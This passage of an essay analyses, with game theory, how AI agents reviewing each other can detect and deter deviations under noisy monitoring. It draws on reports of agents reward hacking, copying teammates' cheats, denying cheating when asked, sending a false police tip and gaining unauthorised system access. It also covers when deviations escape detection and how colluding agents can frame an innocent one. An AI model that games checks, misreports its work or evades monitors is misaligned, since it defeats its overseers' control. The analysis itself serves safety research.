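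Secure equilibria would be harder to find this way than Nash equilibria. To find a Nash equilibrium, agent 2 only has to work out where it can improve its own outcome. To check security, it also has to work out where it could harm agent 1 without worsening its own outcome, which requires knowing what harms agent 1. Each agent would therefore have to reveal some of what it values to the agent that might exploit it.

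### How often AI agents depart from their task

The most direct evidence that AI agents' real objectives can differ from the modelled ones is reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks while violating the task's intent. If φ₂ requires agent 2 to do its task properly, but agent 2's real objective is only to pass the checks, it can win in ways the model omits. For example, if agent 2 can forge approvals in the log that determines its score, it no longer needs agent 1's approval, and agent 1 can't deter it by refusing.

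Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its tracker in December 2026. The reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs where the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and the testers ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

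| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough that a developer should want to know which model runs agent 2. Small differences are less informative, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even the lowest rate, 0.8% per run, matters for agents that work together for a long time, because it gives an agent about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs. Ordinary work probably offers fewer temptations than these scenarios, so the real rate may be much lower.

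Cheating rates also vary with the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. A developer therefore can't predict from a single average how agent 2 will behave in a particular shared code base.

Asking the agent may not help either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. This is a bad sign for any protocol that relies on agents to describe their own preferences. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and language-model judges can also be unreliable, and instead builds detectable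 loopholes into tasks so that software can recognise when an agent uses one.

An agent's effective objective can also change with what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 coding agents working on programming problems that included a faulty test. An agent could pass this test only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could report the test or submit correct code that failed it.

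When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Two other OpenAI models also cheated far more often when the record held a single accepted cheat. The rate for GPT-4.1 rose to 86%, compared with 9% otherwise, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose to 58%, compared with 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model.

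The agents seem to have treated acceptance partly as permission. Without any example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. But rejection didn't undo the effect of seeing a cheat. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

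In mutual review, agent 1's decisions could therefore change what agent 2 is willing to do. If agent 1 approves a change that games the tests because it is copying agent 2's last approval, agent 2 may learn that such changes are acceptable. A candidate objective that seemed implausible when agent 1's developer tested agent 2 alone could then become agent 2's actual objective. For this reason, Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work.

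Some of this drift may be reversible. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first record had been empty. Restarting agents regularly could therefore keep their behaviour closer to what the developer tested. Warnings also helped in one experiment, where 54 of 84 agents cheated without a warning and 18 of 84 did so after an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule.

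## Whether the guarantee holds when deviations are hard to detect

A retaliating strategy takes the true history of the game as input, but real agents have only their own interpretation of that history, which may be wrong. In mutual review, the platform may record every approval and refusal correctly, yet agent 1 still has to judge whether agent 2's objection was honest or obstructive.

Agent 1 can miss a deviation, notice it late, blame the wrong agent, or see a deviation where there was none. Guarding against one of these errors often makes another more likely. For example, an agent that reacts to every suspicious sign misses few deviations but punishes many honest partners.

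### How likely detection must be

Suppose agent 2 gains g from a deviation and retaliation would cost it L. Agent 1 notices the deviation with probability p and retaliates d steps later, and each step of delay multiplies the loss by a discount factor δ. The deviation doesn't pay as long as

p × δ^d × L ≥ g.

| Agent 2's situation | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| gains 1, loses 10 at once | 0.1 |
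| gains 1, loses 10 after 20 steps, with δ = 0.95 | about 0.28 |
| gains 1, loses 10 after 45 steps, with δ = 0.95 | even certain detection is not enough |
| gains nothing, would lose something | anything above 0 |
| has already reached its goal | even certain detection is not enough |

At the exact threshold agent 2 is indifferent, so security requires slightly more than these figures.

Secure equilibria are meant to rule out harm that brings no gain to the agent causing it. Such harm is the easiest to deter, because even a small chance of retaliation leaves that agent worse off. But the gain is seldom exactly zero. Suppose refusing a change without reading it saves agent 2 effort worth 0.2 of an approval, and agent 2 loses one approval each time agent 1 notices such a refusal. To deter these refusals, agent 1 must notice at least one in five.

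Repeated deviations are no easier to deter. If agent 2 keeps deviating, agent 1 is certain to notice eventually. But with p = 0.05, this takes 20 deviations on average, so agent 2 gains an average of 20 before it loses 10.

Missed refusals are especially damaging when agents copy each other and each wins as long as the other approves its changes infinitely often. Suppose agent 1 mistakes one refusal in a hundred for an approval. If agent 2 refuses everything, agent 1 still approves about one change in a hundred forever, so agent 2 wins and agent 1 loses. Copying is therefore no longer secure, however rare the mistakes are.

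A harsher strategy, in which agent 1 approves until it notices a refusal and then refuses forever, still protects agent 1. Agent 1 is certain to notice a refusal eventually, and agent 2 then loses. Copying also works if each agent's payoff is its long-run share of approvals, because refusing everything then cuts agent 2's share from 1 to 0.01.

In the model, a delay in detecting agent 2's refusals does no harm when agent 2 needs infinitely many approvals, because agent 2 always has infinitely many left to lose. The delay matters a great deal when agent 2 needs only finitely many. For example, if agent 2 needs only one security patch merged, agent 1 has to notice the refusals before approving that patch.

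### False alarms and forgiveness

When both agents copy each other, one approval misread as a refusal ends cooperation for good, just as an accidental refusal does. If each reading has a 0.001 chance of this error, cooperation survives 1,000 readings with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, and 5,000 readings with probability below 0.01.

An agent that misreads a refusal as an approval will approve in turn, which can restart cooperation. If false alarms occur at rate a and missed refusals at rate m, two agents that copy each other will, in the long run, approve a share m/(a + m) of changes. If the two rates are equal, that share is 50%, even if both are tiny.

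False alarms also weaken deterrence. If an agent is punished with probability p when it deviates and probability f when it is honest, only the difference p − f discourages it from deviating. With a gain of 1 from deviating, a loss of 10 from punishment, p = 0.15 and f = 0.08, deviating raises the expected loss by only 0.7, so the agent is better off deviating.

Contrite tit-for-tat, under which an agent refuses only in response to an unprovoked refusal, lets agents recover from accidental refusals but not from misread approvals. If agent 1 misreads agent 2's approval as a refusal, it refuses in return and considers its response justified. Agent 2 knows that it approved, so it sees an unprovoked refusal and refuses too. Agent 1 takes this as a second unprovoked refusal. Each agent now believes the other is at fault, and both keep refusing.

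Agent 1 could instead pardon agent 2 at regular intervals, for example by approving every hundredth change whatever agent 2 does. But if it does so forever, agent 2 wins without ever approving anything. Limiting the number of pardons prevents this but only delays the breakdown of cooperation. With ten pardons and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, cooperation lasts through 10,000 readings with probability about 0.58, but through 20,000 with probability about 0.01.

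Forgiveness can safely continue forever if payoffs are long-run shares of approvals. Suppose each agent plays generous tit-for-tat, copying the other agent's last move but forgiving each refusal it notices with probability 1/10. If the agents misread one approval in a thousand as a refusal and one refusal in a thousand as an approval, they approve about 99% of changes, compared with 50% without forgiveness. An agent that refuses everything gets only about 10% of its own changes approved.

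This is not quite an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its own share by slightly less than one percentage point by approving unconditionally. Its misreadings would then no longer provoke the other agent. That deviation also helps the other agent, so it is much less worrying than the deviations secure equilibria are meant to prevent.

### Judging long-run frequencies

A more patient agent would wait for many readings before reacting. The economist Roy Radner analysed such an approach in 1985 for a principal who can't observe an agent's effort. The principal adds up the agent's results over many periods and punishes only if the total is too low.

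Suppose agent 1 misreads 10% of approvals as refusals and 10% of refusals as approvals. An honest agent 2 that approves every change then appears to refuse 10% of them, while an agent 2 that refuses 20% appears to refuse 26%. Agent 1 retaliates if more than 18% of the readings in a block look like refusals.

| Readings in the block | Chance of punishing the honest agent | Chance of missing the one that refuses a fifth |
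|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 1,000 | less than one in a billion | less than one in ten million |

Longer blocks make both errors rarer, whereas a copying agent can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. But the method works only under three conditions. Agent 1 must know its own error rate, or it can't choose the threshold. The errors must be largely independent, since a fault that corrupts a whole block of readings doesn't average out. The harm must build up gradually, because collecting a thousand readings takes too long to prevent sudden harm, such as an agent deleting a database.

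Agent 2 must also be patient. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a loss of 10 at the end of a block of 100 steps counts as only 0.06 at the start. Radner's method comes close to full cooperation only when the players care almost as much about the distant future as about the present.

Even then, agent 2 can exploit the threshold. If it refuses 5% of changes, it appears to refuse 14%, so it nearly always stays below the threshold in a block of 1,000. Agent 1 can limit this harm, but not eliminate it, by moving the threshold closer to 10% as the blocks get longer.

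When each agent needs only infinitely many approvals, the method works almost perfectly. Agent 2 can harm agent 1 only by refusing everything from some point on, after which it appears to refuse 90% of changes. Agent 1 can therefore approve everything at first and switch to refusing forever if more than half the readings in some block look like refusals.

If each block is longer than the last, the chance of a false alarm shrinks so fast that the sum over infinitely many blocks is small. Starting with a block of 18 readings and adding three to each new block keeps the total well under 1%, even if both agents use the rule. Cooperation probably lasts forever, although the readings are a hundred times less reliable than those that ruined cooperation between the copying agents.

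### Shared and private records

Contrite tit-for-tat fails after a misreading because the agents disagree about what happened. A shared record solves this even if the record is sometimes wrong. Suppose both agents go by the platform's log, which wrongly shows a refusal by agent 2. Agent 1 refuses once in return. Agent 2 knows that the entry is false, but the rule requires it to follow the log, so it treats agent 1's refusal as deserved and approves. Agent 2 loses one approval because of the error, and cooperation resumes.

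Game theorists call the shared log imperfect public monitoring, and separate readings imperfect private monitoring. They have studied both through folk theorems, which describe the payoffs that players can sustain in a repeated game. With perfect monitoring and enough patience, players can typically sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

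Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin extended this result to public monitoring in 1994. Their main condition is that each player's deviations change how often the signals appear, and do so differently from other players' deviations. A log that shows only "build failed" may not meet this condition if two agents could cause the same failures.

Private monitoring is harder because a player may not know whether the others think a punishment is under way. Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski proved a folk theorem for almost perfect private monitoring in 2006, and Takuo Sugaya later extended it to noisier monitoring.

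These theorems concern Nash equilibria and their refinements, and some of the best-known constructions are not secure. In 2002, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki built equilibria for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so neither needs to know what the other has seen. But an indifferent player can defect and harm the other without lowering its own payoff, which secure equilibrium forbids.

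Whether information is public or private also determines what algorithms can do. *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (Bouyer, 2017) studies games in which players move simultaneously and learn about each other's moves through signals. If players can receive different signals, no algorithm can decide in general whether a Nash equilibrium exists, even with three players who can only win or lose.

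If everyone receives the same signal and the signals determine everyone's payoffs, Bouyer's algorithm decides whether there is an equilibrium with payoffs in a chosen range. But if payoffs are long-run averages that also depend on private information, the problem is undecidable even with two players. A platform operator who wants to check the platform's rules automatically therefore has a reason to publish the agents' scores as well as their moves.

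### Blaming the wrong agent

With three or more agents, agent 1 may know that somebody deviated without knowing who. If it picks one of k suspects at random to punish, it punishes the culprit with probability 1/k. If deviating brings a gain of 1 and being punished brings a loss of 10, this deters deviation when there are fewer than ten suspects but not when there are more than ten.

The danger is greater if blame reliably falls on another agent. Agent 3 could then deviate to get agent 2 punished, using the retaliation to harm agent 2 without lowering its own payoff.

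In *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015) developed a method for tracking which players are suspected of deviating. In the games they study, players move simultaneously and see the resulting state but not each other's moves. After an unexpected result, the suspects are the players that could have caused it by changing only their own move. A player remains a suspect only if it could have caused every unexpected result so far.

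Suppose two of agent 1's three colleagues review each of its changes by secret ballot, and both must approve. If agents 2 and 3 review a sound change and it fails, both are suspects. If agents 2 and 4 review the next change and it also fails, only agent 2 could have blocked both changes. Rotating reviewer pairs can therefore identify a culprit even though individual votes stay secret.

Bouyer and colleagues turn this reasoning into a two-player "suspect game". Eve proposes a move for every player, and Adam chooses which state follows. Eve wins if no remaining suspect ends up better off than under the agreed play. The researchers can then construct the Nash equilibria of the original game from Eve's winning strategies.

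The suspect game is only polynomially larger than the original game. Deciding whether an equilibrium with chosen winners exists takes polynomial time for Büchi objectives and is NP-complete for reachability and safety objectives. Bouyer and colleagues note that their results on lexicographic preferences also apply to secure equilibria. Bhaduri uses the same construction for equilibria with additional quality requirements.

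The method assumes a single deviator, and colluding agents can make it identify an innocent agent as the deviator. In the secret ballot, agent 3 could block the first change and agent 4 the second, leaving agent 2 as the only suspect. Joint deviations like the attack that METR investigated would therefore defeat the method.

An agent can sometimes help punish a deviation without knowing who deviated. In an example from Bouyer's work on public signals, three players learn from a signal that someone has deviated, but player 2 can't tell whether it was player 1 or player 3. Player 2 must choose a single move that works in both cases. Players 1 and 3 each know what they did, so the innocent one knows who deviated and can choose a move that completes the punishment. The others can't detect one of player 2's possible deviations, but the equilibrium still holds because that deviation doesn't benefit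 player 2.

Other agreements require everyone to know who deviated. Berwanger and Ramanujam (2017), in *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*, point out that before the other players can jointly carry out a grim trigger, the deviator's identity must become common knowledge among them, so that each knows it, knows that the rest know it, and so on. They prove that if the state of the game may be hidden, no algorithm can always tell whether strategies exist that achieve this. If players can see the state and only the moves are hidden, such an algorithm exists.

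One example is a network whose nodes either beep or stay silent, where a silent node can hear only whether at least one neighbour beeped. For deviations to be detected, each must have at least two witnesses, and news of it must reach every other node by two separate routes.

A single witness isn't enough because it might be lying. If agent 2 refuses agent 1's change in a private message, agent 3 hears only an accusation and can't tell which of the two is at fault. Agents that want others to join in retaliation therefore need witnesses or a log that the accused can't alter.

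Long-run frequencies can also help to assign blame when no single move is suspicious. *Identifying the Deviator* (Alon, Gunby and colleagues, 2022) begins with an example in which Alice and Bob take turns reporting the results of fair coin tosses. Either could invent results, and no individual report would prove it. The paper shows that if the players would have reached a given target by following their prescribed strategies, but miss it because one of them deviated, an outside observer can identify that player. This may help with auditing AI agents that are supposed to randomise, for instance when choosing which changes to inspect closely. However, the result assumes that the observer knows the prescribed strategies and sees all the reports.

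### Finding strategies that use only what an agent can see

A designer searching for an equilibrium can account for the limits on what each agent observes. In *Doomsday Equilibria for Omega-Regular Games*, Chatterjee and colleagues do this for doomsday equilibria, in which any player that loses makes everyone else lose too. Each player must make the same move after any two histories it cannot tell apart.

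A suitable equilibrium exists if there is a play on which everyone wins and which meets two further conditions:

- At every point, each player can still retaliate using only what it sees.
- Any other play that looks the same to a player either makes that player win too or makes everyone lose.

Under the second condition, an undetected deviation must either harm no one or ruin the outcome for everyone. In a variant of the paper's information-sharing game, the three players can't tell which of the others sent the information they receive. They agree that players 1 and 2 will send and player 3 won't. If player 2 stops and player 3 starts, player 1 doesn't notice but still gets its information. If neither sends, player 1 notices and stops too.

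In mutual review, the same condition fails if agent 1 never learns what happened to its changes. Agent 2 could then refuse them all without agent 1 noticing, and still win. If agent 1 instead gets a correct report once a week, it can retaliate in time, because both agents need infinitely many approvals.

Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is EXPTIME-complete for reachability, safety, Büchi and parity objectives, for any number of players. The problem remains decidable because the equilibrium requires each player to be able to retaliate alone, so players who see different things never have to coordinate a punishment.

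Assume-guarantee synthesis, the method that recovered Peterson's mutual-exclusion protocol, originally gave each process access to all the other's variables, so process 1's waiting condition could depend on a private variable of process 2. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Concurrent Reactive Programs with Partial Information* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues) lets the designer specify which variables each process may read. This restriction makes the general problem undecidable, but limiting each process's memory makes it decidable again.

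| Type of specification | Full information | Partial information | Partial information, limited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety | polynomial time | undecidable | NP-complete |
| GR(1): if some events recur forever, so do others | polynomial time | undecidable | NP-complete |
| linear temporal logic (LTL) | 2EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | PSPACE-complete |

The tool starts with a small amount of memory and gradually allows more. It eventually finds a solution if one exists, but may search forever if there isn't one.

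When Bloem and colleagues allowed each process to read only the turn variable and the other's flag, Peterson's protocol was the only solution. They also removed the turn variable and let the tool add one bit of memory. In 74 seconds, it found a working protocol that ignored the flags. This result is stronger evidence for the algorithm than the original experiment was.

Another example closely resembles mutual review. Two processes share files, and each must download infinitely often but can do so only while the other uploads. Purely cooperative synthesis produced a program in which changing one process could leave the other unable to download. Assume-guarantee synthesis avoided this problem and took one second. The tool also repaired a real bug in a simplified Linux device driver in 54 seconds.

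These programs are small, and partial information in them means only that a process can't see some variables. It reads the others without error. Modeling an agent that sometimes mistakes an honest objection for an obstructive one would require probabilities, which neither this method nor the one for doomsday equilibria includes.

### How well AI agents notice problems

Retaliation requires an agent to look for a deviation, recognise it and act. If agent 1 inspects half of agent 2's decisions, recognises half of the deviations it inspects and responds to half of those, agent 2 faces retaliation with probability 0.125. That is barely enough to deter agent 2 if it would gain 1 from deviating and lose 10 from retaliation.

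Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found weaknesses at each of these stages when agents work in teams. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to meet both targets.

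The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases than a single agent's. The average share caught was about 59 percentage points lower for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, but only about 1 point lower for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview teams were less likely than a single agent to test the complete program or to discover that it would harm patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it.

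Srinivasan and colleagues then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explained across all five models.

| What the comparison takes into account | Remaining advantage of a single agent |
|---|---|
| only the model and the way the agents were organised | 24 points |
| also whether any agent tested the program | 18 points |
| also whether any agent discovered harm | 17 points |
| also whether any agent tried to fix it | 4 points |

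The largest drop comes at the last step, so failing to act on a problem seems to have mattered more than failing to look for it. Game models of retaliation usually assume that an agent will respond to a deviation it notices.

Peer review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to check the whole system's safety. This is discouraging for mutual review, where each agent's protection depends on its own vigilance. Making one agent responsible for the whole system's safety worked better, and adding a written safety specification made the improvement more reliable.

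The study measured how agents check shared work, not how they detect rivals. All the agents ran on Claude models and pursued a common goal, so none had a reason to hide anything. An agent that guards its own interests might check more carefully, but a rival might also be harder to check. In a second task of building a news recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap less clearly. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours and had access to each run's final result while doing so.

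Detection can be slow even when a developer controls the agent and keeps its records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages.

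CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip, though the interval includes any time between discovering the problem and reporting it.

Whether retaliation after 81 days could deter an agent depends heavily on its patience. Suppose the agent gains 1 by deviating and loses 10 if it is caught. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, deterrence requires a detection probability of about 0.23. With a factor of 0.95, the delayed loss is equivalent to an immediate loss of less than 0.2, so even certain detection would not deter the agent. An agent whose task ended in July would have nothing left to lose by October, although its developer might.

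A deviation can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The scan found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Anthropic identified those transcripts only in August.

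Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. At this scale, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 would raise about 481,000 false alarms, so an agent that retaliated after every alarm would almost always punish honest behaviour. Agents from rival companies would face the same problem with less evidence, since they normally can't read each other's transcripts.
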